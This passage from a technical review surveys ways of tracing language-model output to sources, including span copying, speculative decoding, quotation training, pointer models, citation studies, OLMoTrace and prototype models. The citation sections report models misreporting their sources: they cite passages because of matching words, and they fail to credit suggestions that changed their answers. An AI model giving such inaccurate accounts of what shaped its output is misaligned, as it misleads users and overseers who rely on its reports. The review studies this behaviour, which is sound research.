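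Some of NEST's unsupported facts may be true. In the FActScore study, human annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because they found no mention of it in his Wikipedia article, but the newspaper's article does mention him. A system that copies from many pages is more likely to have true facts marked unsupported in this way than one that uses only the person's own page. The FActScore software also checks against an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia by default, and editors may have changed or deleted some sentences NEST copied from the 2021 version. These mismatches probably explain only a small part of the 61% failure rate.

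### Question answering and common misconceptions

NEST helped much less on factual questions than on biographies. Li and colleagues used four sets of questions and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. The table gives the average over the four sets.

| System | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat alone | 35.0% | 37.2% | 44.1% |
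| With kNN-LM | 37.2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| With NEST | 37.1% | 38.4% | 45.2% |
| With in-context retrieval | 43.7% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| With NEST and in-context retrieval | 44.1% | 45.7% | 49.8% |

NEST and kNN-LM did equally well, so copying longer spans didn't help the models find more answers. When the smallest model answered Natural Questions, it took 93.4% of its words from the corpus, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 43.2%. With passages in the prompt, its accuracy reached 48.4%.

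TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the one test where NEST clearly beat in-context retrieval. The score measures how much more an answer resembles a true reference answer than a false one. The largest model scored 0.70 both with and without NEST, but only 0.40 with passages in the prompt. The smaller models showed the same pattern, except that NEST raised their scores slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that a question about astrology, for example, retrieves passages that describe astrological beliefs, and the model then repeats them as fact. NEST changes only the choice of output words, so the passages may be less likely to mislead the model. The result is weak evidence about truthfulness, because the score compares wording, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its resemblance to either reference answer.

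### Speed

Copying several words at once also saves time. With the largest model, NEST wrote biographies 1.8 times as fast as the model alone, including the time for its searches, whereas kNN-LM had made generation many times slower. The comparison somewhat favours NEST because Li and colleagues ran the base model with research software that wasn't optimized for speed.

Speeding up the base model leaves less time for drafts to save. *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026) reports that a separate draft model saved time with a slow large model, but slowed generation by a factor of two to three once the large model reused its earlier computations. Drafts from stored text still saved time because they took less than a thousandth of a second to produce. NEST's drafts require more computation because it has to encode 40 passages and search them at every step.

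### When retrieved text only saves time

Some systems look similar to NEST but retrieve spans only to make generation faster. A match between their output and a source means something quite different from a match in NEST.

*REST* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) replaced the small draft model with a datastore of existing text. REST searches the datastore for the last 16 tokens, trying shorter sequences until it finds a match. It collects the words that followed each match and gives the most frequent continuations to the large model to check. The model chooses its own token at each position, and REST accepts a draft only up to the first token that differs. The output is therefore identical to what the model would have written alone, but REST produced it 1.62 to 2.36 times as fast.

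Suppose the model is about to write "November 1968", and the datastore proposes "November 1968" from an article on Harrison. REST accepts both words, and a log could link them to the article. Without the article, the model would still write the same words, but more slowly. If the article had said "November 1969", the model would have rejected the year and written "1968". The match shows that the article is consistent with the model's output, so in Worledge and colleagues' terms the link is corroborative, not contributive. The article may have influenced the model during training, particularly if the datastore contains the training text, but a match can't establish that.

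The sources may also be poor evidence. For its chat models, REST used a datastore of about 774,000 conversations that ChatGPT had generated, so a link could lead to another model's unsupported claim. *Trajectory-Retrieval Speculative Decoding* (2026) takes its drafts from the model's own earlier output, and a link would then lead back to the same model.

Some newer systems relax the check to accept more retrieved text, so the source can affect the output. *When, What, and How* (2025) applies the strict rule to drafts from a small model and a looser one to retrieved drafts. *SENSE* (Chen, Liao and Wang, 2026) searches by the model's internal vectors, so it can retrieve text that expresses a similar idea in different words. It accepts any token that matches the model's first choice. Where the model is uncertain, it also accepts a token among the model's top three choices, or an isolated mismatch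 in text that otherwise agrees. For instance, if the model is uncertain between "glad" and "happy", the retrieved text can determine which word appears.

With this rule, SENSE was up to 3.26 times as fast as the model alone and kept about 98% of the model's accuracy on average. Chen and colleagues also tried much looser settings, which accepted any of the top ten choices and required very little uncertainty. SENSE then ran about eight times as fast as the model alone, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 98% to between 12% and 18%. The datastore in this test held the model's own solutions to other problems, so SENSE was probably inserting steps from the wrong solutions.

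Even the normal settings can change a factual answer. Asked who had a number one hit in the 1970s with "Kiss You All Over", the model on its own answered Brotherhood of Man, and SENSE answered Wham! The correct answer is the American band Exile. Chen and colleagues blame the model's lack of knowledge. That is reasonable, since both answers were wrong, but the looser check evidently changed which wrong answer it gave. They don't show the retrieved drafts, so "Wham!" may have come from the datastore, or the model may have generated it after accepting an earlier retrieved word. A log of every accepted token that differed from the model's first choice would help to settle this, because it would show where the retrieved text directly changed the output.

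## Copying from retrieved passages in the prompt

NEST copies spans from its corpus while it chooses each word. Other systems from 2025 and 2026 use ordinary in-context retrieval and get the model to quote the passages in its prompt. A model can also write citations, but Chen, Li and colleagues observe in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that these typically point to whole sentences or paragraphs. An exact quotation is easier to trace because a reader can search the passage for the words.

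### Prompting a model to quote

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, introduced CopyPasteLLM, a chat model trained to reuse the wording of the passages in its prompt. They began with three ways to make existing models quote. In CP-Order, the model extracts the relevant sentences, software checks that each one closely matches the original, and the model then chooses only their order. CP-Link also lets the model write linking sentences of up to 15 words. CP-Refine uses language models as a writer and a reviewer. The writer drafts an answer, the reviewer gives feedback on how to copy more or make the answer more relevant, and they repeat this for up to five rounds.

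Two automated checkers judged whether the passages supported the answers. Averaged over three datasets, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72% when simply prompted to rely on the passages, 81% with CP-Link, 89% with CP-Refine and 91% with CP-Order. CP-Refine's text was the most fluent of the four.

Copied sentences have an advantage on such a test because a passage nearly always supports its own sentences. Yet CP-Order scored only 76% with one checker on one of the datasets, which suggests that the checker makes many mistakes.

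### Copy coverage and density

Long and colleagues measure copying by comparing the finished answer with the passages. Going through the answer from left to right, they take the longest run of tokens at each point that also occurs in the passages. Each such run is a fragment, even if it is a single token. They then compute

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

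where |A| is the number of tokens in the answer and |f| the number in a fragment. A 20-token answer with copied fragments of 8 and 4 tokens has a coverage of 12/20 = 0.6 and a density of (64 + 16)/20 = 4. If the same 12 tokens were scattered singly through the answer, coverage would still be 0.6, but density would also be only 0.6. Density divided by coverage gives the length of the fragment that a typical copied token belongs to, which is about 6.7 tokens in the first case.

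Unlike NEST's attribution ratio, coverage counts every token that matches, even a common word such as "the" that the model didn't copy. This is why a Llama-3-8B model that was only told to rely on its passages had a median coverage of 0.55 and a density of 2.7. CopyPasteLLM, built on the same model, had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, so its typical copied token was in a fragment of about 12 tokens.

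The case for copying began with RAGTruth, a dataset of six models' answers to 839 questions, in which annotators marked the words that the passages didn't support. The models that copied more, by both measures, had fewer unsupported words. Long and colleagues show this in a plot but give no correlation coefficient. With only six models, the pattern could also reflect ability, since a better model might both copy more and make fewer mistakes. A stronger test would compare answers from the same model that copy a lot with ones that copy little.

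### Training on 365 examples

CopyPasteLLM learns to quote without special prompts. The training starts from 365 questions with passages and proceeds in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 answers each question in six ways, three with the copying methods and three with ordinary prompts.
2. Automated filters remove answers that are poorly supported, irrelevant or disfluent, or that copy too little.
3. Another language model compares the remaining answers in pairs and ranks them by how badly they distort the passages or link unrelated statements.
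4. Where the dataset has an answer key, the procedure adds the expected answer to the end of the best copying response and wrong answers to the other copying responses.

Each question yields about five pairs of responses, each pair containing one preferred and one rejected response. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

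Without the fourth step, which Long and colleagues call answer stamping, accuracy often fell close to that of the original model. Training on ordinary responses instead of copied ones also gave worse results, so copying helped, but much of the improvement depended on showing the model which final answer to give.

### Following a passage that is wrong

The main test uses questions from FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contain planted falsehoods. If a passage says the moon is made of marshmallows (the example in the benchmark's full title), then "marshmallows" counts as the correct answer when the question asks what the moon is made of. A high score therefore means that the model follows its source even when the source is wrong.

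The table shows results for methods applied to Llama-3-8B. The column for ConFiQA, another set of questions with altered facts, averages the test's three parts. In the columns for chosen options, the model picks from a list. In the column for written answers, it explains its reasoning, and the score is the share of responses that contain the expected answer.

| Method | Training examples | FaithEval, chosen option | FaithEval, written answer | ConFiQA, chosen option |
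|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to rely on the passage | none | 67.1% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| CoCoLex | none | 69.2% | 17.9% | 46.2% |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 22.5% | 77.1% |
| Canoe | 10,000 | 71.4% | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 36.7% | 89.8% |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8% | 37.2% | 83.8% |

CopyPasteLLM's 92.8% is 12.6 points above the best competing method, but the comparison is uneven because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed these from the test, but the model had still trained on the same kind of question. Context-DPO, which trained on ConFiQA, beat CopyPasteLLM by 6 points on that dataset. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the two were about equal on ConFiQA, even though CopyPasteLLM hadn't trained on it.

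The 92.8% score is also weak evidence about quotation, because in that test the model outputs only a letter, A, B, C or D, and copies no text. When the model wrote out an answer, it gave the expected one 37.2% of the time, only slightly more often than Context-DPO did. All the scores for written answers are low partly because FaithEval's expected answers are long and a response has to match them exactly.

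CoCoLex, which copies from the passage during decoding, shows that more copying isn't always better. Its median coverage was 0.99 and its density about 50, yet its written responses contained the expected answer only half as often as those of a model told to rely on the passage. Long and colleagues call this "blind copying", because the method seems to reproduce the passage without selecting the part that answers the question.

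More capable models don't necessarily do well on FaithEval. GPT-4o scored 47.5%, against 66.5% for Llama-3-8B, and Long and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on their parametric knowledge. If GPT-4o rejected planted answers in favour of true ones, its lower score reflects better factual accuracy. Which behaviour is preferable depends on the use. A company's assistant should follow the current price list over its memory of an old one, but a medical assistant should not repeat a misprinted dose.

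CopyPasteLLM also did better when the passages were correct. Across three base models, average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7% on unaltered ConFiQA passages and on questions about medical research. The improvement was largest where the evidence was clear. Llama-3-8B improved from 75.5% to 86.9% on medical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% where they had initially disagreed. A newer Llama model got slightly worse on the disputed questions. Long and colleagues explain that an ambiguous passage may contain no phrase that settles the question.

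To find out why the training works, the researchers ran CopyPasteLLM with and without the passages and compared the tokens it considered at each step. With the passages, it gave less weight to the tokens it preferred without them, so the training seems to have made it rely less on parametric knowledge and more on the passages. But the method identifies the passages' contribution by matching words, so it can't show that a particular quotation came from a particular sentence.

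### Errors in exact quotation

CopyPasteLLM generates its quotations one token at a time from its ordinary vocabulary, so nothing guarantees that they are exact. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models reproduce a span when told to copy it word for word, and introduces CopyGen, a system built to reduce the errors.

They found two main types of error. In an internal mismatch, the model replaces a token in the middle of the span. For example, one model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" while copying a random key. In a boundary overrun, the model copies correctly but continues past the end of the requested span. A model can also stop too early. One that was asked for a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence and left out how the researchers had treated the control cells.

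A program could catch the mismatch by searching the passage for the quotation. It would miss the other two errors because every quoted word does appear in the passage. The shortened quotation is the most worrying for support, since the missing sentence might contain an exception or a condition.

CopyGen works alongside an unmodified model. Once at least the last five tokens of the output match a run in the source, a small trained network decides whether to start copying. Another small network proposes how long the copied span should be.

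The third decision is when to stop. CopyGen runs the proposed tokens through the language model and computes a margin for each:

$$\Delta = \text{score of the source token} - \text{score of the best alternative}$$

A third small network adds a correction *b*, and CopyGen accepts tokens while Δ + *b* is above zero. Suppose the source has "IPv", which scores 0.5 less than "Ipv", so Δ is −0.5. The model alone would write "Ipv", but a correction of +1 raises the sum to +0.5, and CopyGen copies "IPv". Near the end of a span, a negative correction can stop the copying even though the model would have continued.

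The correction has to depend on the context, because adding a fixed bonus to every margin makes mismatches less likely but overruns more likely. For one model, a bonus of 1 raised average accuracy on the three realistic tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the trained correction raised it to 72.9%.

The benchmark has four tasks: extracting clauses from contracts, quoting passages from scientific articles, explaining and quoting blocks of code, and copying random keys. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly, apart from harmless differences in spacing. The table averages the results of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. Fine-tuning here means training the language model further on examples of the same task.

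| Task | Model alone | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

CopyGen clearly helped models without fine-tuning and made them about 15 times as fast, because they could output many tokens at once. For fine-tuned models, almost all the improvement came from random keys.

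The contract scores probably reflect the task's formatting demands more than the models' ability to copy. The model has to put several clauses into a structured format, with the right headings and line breaks, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. A few hundred training examples raised accuracy from 14% to 95%, so the models could evidently copy the text once they had learned the format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model tested without fine-tuning or CopyGen, copied 99% of the random keys correctly but only 56% of the contract answers.

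CopyGen takes every accepted span from a known position, so it could record where those words came from. The source text can also replace what the model would have written, as with "IPv", whereas the drafts in REST never change the output. Zhang and colleagues don't use the positions for attribution, and their benchmark specifies which text to copy, for instance by its heading or opening words. The results therefore don't show whether a model would choose a passage that supports its claim.

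### A pointer to earlier words

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built copying into the model itself. About 60% of the tokens in a typical collection of training text have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. An ordinary model has to choose such a token again from its whole vocabulary. A Copy-Paste Language Model (CPLM) has a second output component that can instead point to an earlier position and propose the token there.

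The pointer gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. If a token occurs at several positions, their weights are added together to give its probability, $p_{\text{CP}}$. The model then mixes this with the prediction from its vocabulary:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{CP}}(v), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

As in kNN-LM, the interpolation weight λ multiplies the copied distribution. The model recalculates λ for every token. The number *c* is the probability of a special "copy" entry added to the vocabulary, and *s* is the probability that the pointer selects nothing to copy and the token is chosen from the vocabulary instead.

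Suppose the prompt contains a passage on *Wonderwall Music* and another on the *White Album*, each with the date 1968. The model has written "Harrison's first solo album came out in November". Here *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, so λ is 0.4. The probability of "1968" from the vocabulary is 0.5.

| Source of the probability | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1968" in the *Wonderwall Music* passage, pointer weight 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 | 36% |
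| "1968" in the *White Album* passage, pointer weight 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 | 18% |
| The vocabulary | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 | 45% |

The total is 0.66. Unlike a list of passages in the prompt, the pointer weights show exactly which occurrences of "1968" contributed. They don't cover the 45% from the vocabulary, which the passages may also have affected, because the model's attention layers process them too. In a 135-million-parameter CPLM, the average λ was only about 0.09. A pointer can also lead to the question or to the model's own earlier words instead of a passage.

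### What the pointer improves

Godey and Artzi trained CPLMs with up to 1.7 billion parameters and compared them with otherwise identical models. The CPLMs' average accuracy on seven standard tests was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. After both kinds of model were trained on instructions, the CPLMs' advantage on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests averaged between 1.2 and 5.1 points.

The largest gains were in models whose ordinary layers can access only the last 256 tokens. In a test of finding a seven-digit number hidden in a text of up to 64,000 tokens, the pointer raised such a model's success rate from 14% to 99%. For models whose layers can access the whole text, the rate rose only from 50% to 55%.

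Much of the general improvement seems to come from better training rather than from copying. In an ordinary model, the training signal passes through the vocabulary layer, which loses most of it before it reaches the rest of the network. The pointer gives the signal a second route. When Godey and Artzi blocked this route during training but kept the pointer, only about a quarter of the improvement remained. CPLMs were also better at predicting tokens that they hardly copied.

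A related experiment used models that predict single bytes, where the vocabulary is so small that the layer loses no signal. The pointer's average λ was 0.11, slightly higher than in the comparable token model, but predictions didn't improve. A pointer can therefore receive substantial weight for output that an ordinary model would have predicted equally well.

### When the pointer is the only route to the documents

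The retrieval experiment comes closer to isolating the documents' influence. Godey and Artzi trained their 1.7-billion-parameter models on HotpotQA, mixing irrelevant paragraphs with the two needed to answer each question. They then tested them on 200 questions, with 5 to 500 irrelevant paragraphs each.

In one version, the model could read all the paragraphs as usual. In the second, it encoded each paragraph separately and could reach them only through the pointer while answering. With five irrelevant paragraphs, the CPLMs in the second version kept 90% to 97% of their usual accuracy. With 500, they still answered 34% to 38% of the questions correctly. Ordinary models with access only to the paragraphs' vectors from the last layer scored about 14%, no better than a model that never saw the paragraphs. The pointer also needed about one-fiftieth of the memory a model normally uses to keep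 all the paragraphs available.

This second version is more promising for tracing because the vocabulary's prediction can't draw on the paragraphs directly. Any direct contribution from them has to pass through the pointer and appear in its weights. The paragraphs can still influence the vocabulary's prediction indirectly, through words already copied. For example, after copying "George" from a paragraph, the model may add "Harrison" from parametric knowledge, and the trace for that word would show little contribution from the paragraph.

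Godey and Artzi report how often the model points to earlier tokens and how far back, but they don't test whether those tokens support the answer. HotpotQA would make a first test of this easy because it identifies the two relevant paragraphs for each question. Researchers could count how often the largest pointer weight falls in one of them, then delete that paragraph and see whether the answer changes. For now, a CPLM points to one token at a time, so a phrase may combine words from several places, as in kNN-LM. Godey and Artzi leave copying whole spans, and copying text from outside the prompt, to future work.

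## How built-in traces compare with citations and later matching

A developer can link a model's output to sources in three main ways. The system can copy words from an indexed source and record their position, the model can write a citation as part of its answer, or a separate program can search for matching text once the answer is finished.

| Method | Provenance | Support | Faithful attribution |
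|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a span | Exact position of the copied words | Needs checking in context | The source supplied the words, though the model might have written them anyway |
| Citation written by the model | Names a document, but doesn't record where the words came from | Needs checking | Not guaranteed, because the model can cite a document it didn't rely on |
| Search for matches afterwards | Shows where the same words occur, but not where the output came from | Needs checking | Not established, because the search happens after the model has written the answer |

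When a model copies a span, the exact source of that text is known, but a reader still has to check that the source supports the new sentence. NEST's biographies, for example, contained many unsupported claims. Citations and later matches need the same check, and they also don't show whether the source influenced the answer.

### Correct and faithful citations

Post-rationalization can produce correct or incorrect citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one page that says it is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from its weights and then cites the first page, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it instead cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

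Wallat and colleagues tested for this behaviour in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. The bare phrase provides no evidence, so a model that cites what it relied on should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was a random document.

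These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the added phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with that control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

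The main version of the test added the words to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about web text. The control rate was zero because removing the words restored the original prompt and the model always chose its most likely token.

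In one test, the researchers added words to a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model then cited the passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. In the control, without the added words, it did so 100% of the time because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited, so the high rate after the change is not evidence that the added words caused the citations.

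Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text, where its rate was 5.9%. The rewards depended on the answer and, for one agent, on its search steps, so citing the wrong passage did not lower an agent's reward.

The models and scoring differ too much to compare the 57% directly with the newer rates. Both experiments show that matching words can change which passage a model cites, but they don't show that the answer came from the model's weights. The model may have read about the Joker in the Ledger article and then chosen its citation by looking for similar words. Khan and Bhuyan add that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

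### How a model decides to cite

Looking inside the model can help separate the choice of a citation from the choice of an answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. The model was supposed to cite the document only if it used it.

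The researchers then copied internal vectors from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured the change in the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. Suppose this preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's output into the run with the irrelevant document raises the preference to 1, that component has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

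No single component controlled citation. Disrupting one part of the model's attention removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one such part typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Copying the vector at the name "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The vector seems to record whether the document mentioned the same name.

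Van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala". It wasn't among the most decisive representations, so they suggest that citation may depend partly on matching names, in a process separate from finding the answer. Their evidence for this separation is indirect because they didn't trace how the model produced the answer. The test also made name matching unusually useful, since the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A harder test would include documents about Uganda that don't name its capital.

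The researchers could also control citation by scaling the output of the components they had found. A 20% increase restored more than 90% of missing citations, and a 40% reduction removed 9 of 13 unnecessary ones. On HotpotQA, which requires several documents, the same method raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components clearly affect how readily the model cites, but adjusting them doesn't make it good at choosing sources.

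A model's internal vectors may also show whether an answer came from its weights or its prompt. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples in which only one of these sources could supply a name. If a model could recall the name without the passage, they removed the name from the passage. Otherwise, they left it in. They then trained a small classifier on the model's vectors to distinguish the two cases. It reached an F1 score of up to 0.96 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), while classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67.

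Such a classifier could flag an answer that cites a document but seems to come from the model's memory. It can't identify which document the model used, and its training examples leave out the common case in which the model has memorized a fact that also appears in a passage it is given.

### Whether models name what changed their answers

Removing a piece of information and asking again is a more direct test of influence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models questions along with a suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four attempts without it, and as non-influential if the model rejected it or gave that answer in at least three of them. Each response had to end with a line naming any information the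 answer depended on.

The table shows some of the results on 1,708 questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model credits influential suggestions and how often it correctly gives no credit to the others, so a model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50.

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
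| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after CREDIT training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

When a user's suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the eleven frontier models tested credited it no more than 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini often gave credit, but it did so almost as often when the suggestion hadn't mattered. A model may treat a user's guess differently from a retrieved document, so these rates don't directly measure how faithfully the models cite documents.

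CREDIT, a training method from Zhou and colleagues, uses the same removal test. The model answers a question, the test measures what influenced the answer, and the method rewrites only the final line to match that measurement. The model then trains on the corrected responses. The training examples included retrieved passages. On a set of passages written to argue for wrong answers, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning worked less well. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning, which users don't see, but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer.

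The trained model still tended to mistake agreement for influence. In a sample of 2,121 responses, it wrongly credited the information it had received 142 times, and in 139 of those cases its answer agreed with that information.

An operator could apply the same test to a copied span by removing its source page and generating the answer again several times. But repeating the test for every source of every answer would take a lot of computation, and another page might supply the same words.

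### Citations in search-based systems

Faithfulness aside, many citations in current systems don't support the claims they accompany. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They downloaded the cited pages and used GPT-4o mini to compare each page with the sentence that cited it. This gave them 761,495 citations to evaluate.

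The judge found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source, with rates for individual models ranging from 12.3% to 44.9%. On a separate measure, 27.1% of citations were to a type of source that didn't suit the subject. For example, a personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

Models often ranked differently on the two measures. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A system that copied from the pages would not invent quotations, but it could still copy from an unreliable blog or quote a sentence out of context.

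The researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because the missing pages were often forums. That assumption is reasonable for the rate of unsuitable sources, but a missing forum page could still have supported the claim that cited it. The judge agreed well with human annotators, but it compared each sentence with the downloaded page, which may differ from the text the model received.

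*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies a separate failure, in which the cited web address doesn't exist. A program can detect many such addresses by trying to open them, but checking whether a real page supports a claim requires reading the page.

### OLMoTrace and matches in the training data

A program can also look for sources without using the model. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a finished answer and finds runs of words that also appear in the model's training data. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. For the largest of these, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

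Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Each entry represents the text from that position onwards. Suppose the entire training data were "The album came out in November 1968". Sorted alphabetically, with numbers first, the entries would be:

1. "1968"
2. "album came out in November 1968"
3. "came out in November 1968"
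4. "in November 1968"
5. "November 1968"
6. "out in November 1968"
7. "The album came out in November 1968"

If the model writes "out in November 1970", the program finds where that phrase belongs in the sorted list, between entries 6 and 7. The entry with the longest matching beginning must be next to that place, so the program only has to check those two. Entry 6 has the longest match, "out in November". Because each comparison can rule out half the remaining entries, a list of 4.6 trillion entries would need only about 42 comparisons.

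OLMoTrace repeats this search from every position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common each word is. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the speed test, gets up to 23 matches, each with up to ten documents. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

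The program ranks documents by the words they share with the whole conversation, to put the most useful ones first. A human expert rated the relevance of an early version's results for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o gave that version slightly lower ratings of 1.73 and 1.28, and gave the final version 1.82 and 1.50. A document could score well on relevance without supporting the model's claim.

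### Why a match doesn't show influence

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the phrase from any of thousands of documents, or produced it by combining patterns from texts that never contain it. OLMoTrace also misses documents from which the model learned a fact if they word it differently from the answer. In one example, it finds a calculation from a mathematics answer word for word in the training data, but the match doesn't show whether the model memorized the calculation or worked it out.

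The warning is easy to overlook. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, labels OLMoTrace's matches "influential samples". The same review describes influence functions, which address the causal question more directly by estimating how a model's predictions would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. They chose matching partly because they expect documents with the same wording to be influential, an assumption that may often be true but that the search doesn't test.

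OLMoTrace is still useful for checking facts. In another example, a model says the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. A user can often follow the link to the original web page and judge how reliable it is. The page can then support the claim even if it had no influence on the model's output.

### Prototype Language Models

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to make the influence of training data easier to trace by changing the model itself. Their architecture, PRISM, learns a set of vectors called prototypes, each of which represents a group of similar contexts in the training data. For example, one prototype might represent places where a text is about to give an album's release date.

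Before choosing a token, PRISM compares its internal vector *z* with every prototype and keeps a small number of the most similar ones. It multiplies each prototype $p_i$ by its similarity $a_i$ and adds up the results. Whatever part of *z* this sum leaves out is the residual, *r*. The scores for the next token are then

$$\text{scores} = W r + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)$$

where *W* is the ordinary output layer, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model is about to write "1968". A prototype for album release dates has a similarity of 0.8 and gives "1968" a score of 3, so it contributes 2.4. Another, for events of the 1960s, contributes 0.5, and the residual contributes 0.6. The total is 3.5, and the release-date prototype supplies about 69% of it.

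Training keeps the prototypes close to real text by pulling each one towards the most similar context in the current batch, and each context towards its most similar prototype. It also penalizes large residuals. PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models on standard tests or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. PRISM traced predictions to training data about 500 times as fast as comparable methods for ordinary models that used the same amount of memory.

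A prototype is still linked to training text much more loosely than a copied span is. A copied span has a position in one document, and even a neighbour's share in kNN-LM belongs to one stored occurrence. A prototype is more like the centre of a cluster and may not match any training example. PRISM can show exactly how much the album prototype added to the score for "1968", but the documents displayed beside it are those with similar contexts, and there may be none that contain that date or support the sentence.

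The residual also limits what the prototypes explain. Because it supplies whatever they miss, the scores always equal what the output layer would compute from *z* directly, and all the earlier layers work as in an ordinary model. An operator can test a prototype's effect by suppressing it and seeing how the output changes, but this doesn't show what would have happened if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Ley and colleagues leave attribution for whole sequences and documents to future work.

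### Checking support automatically

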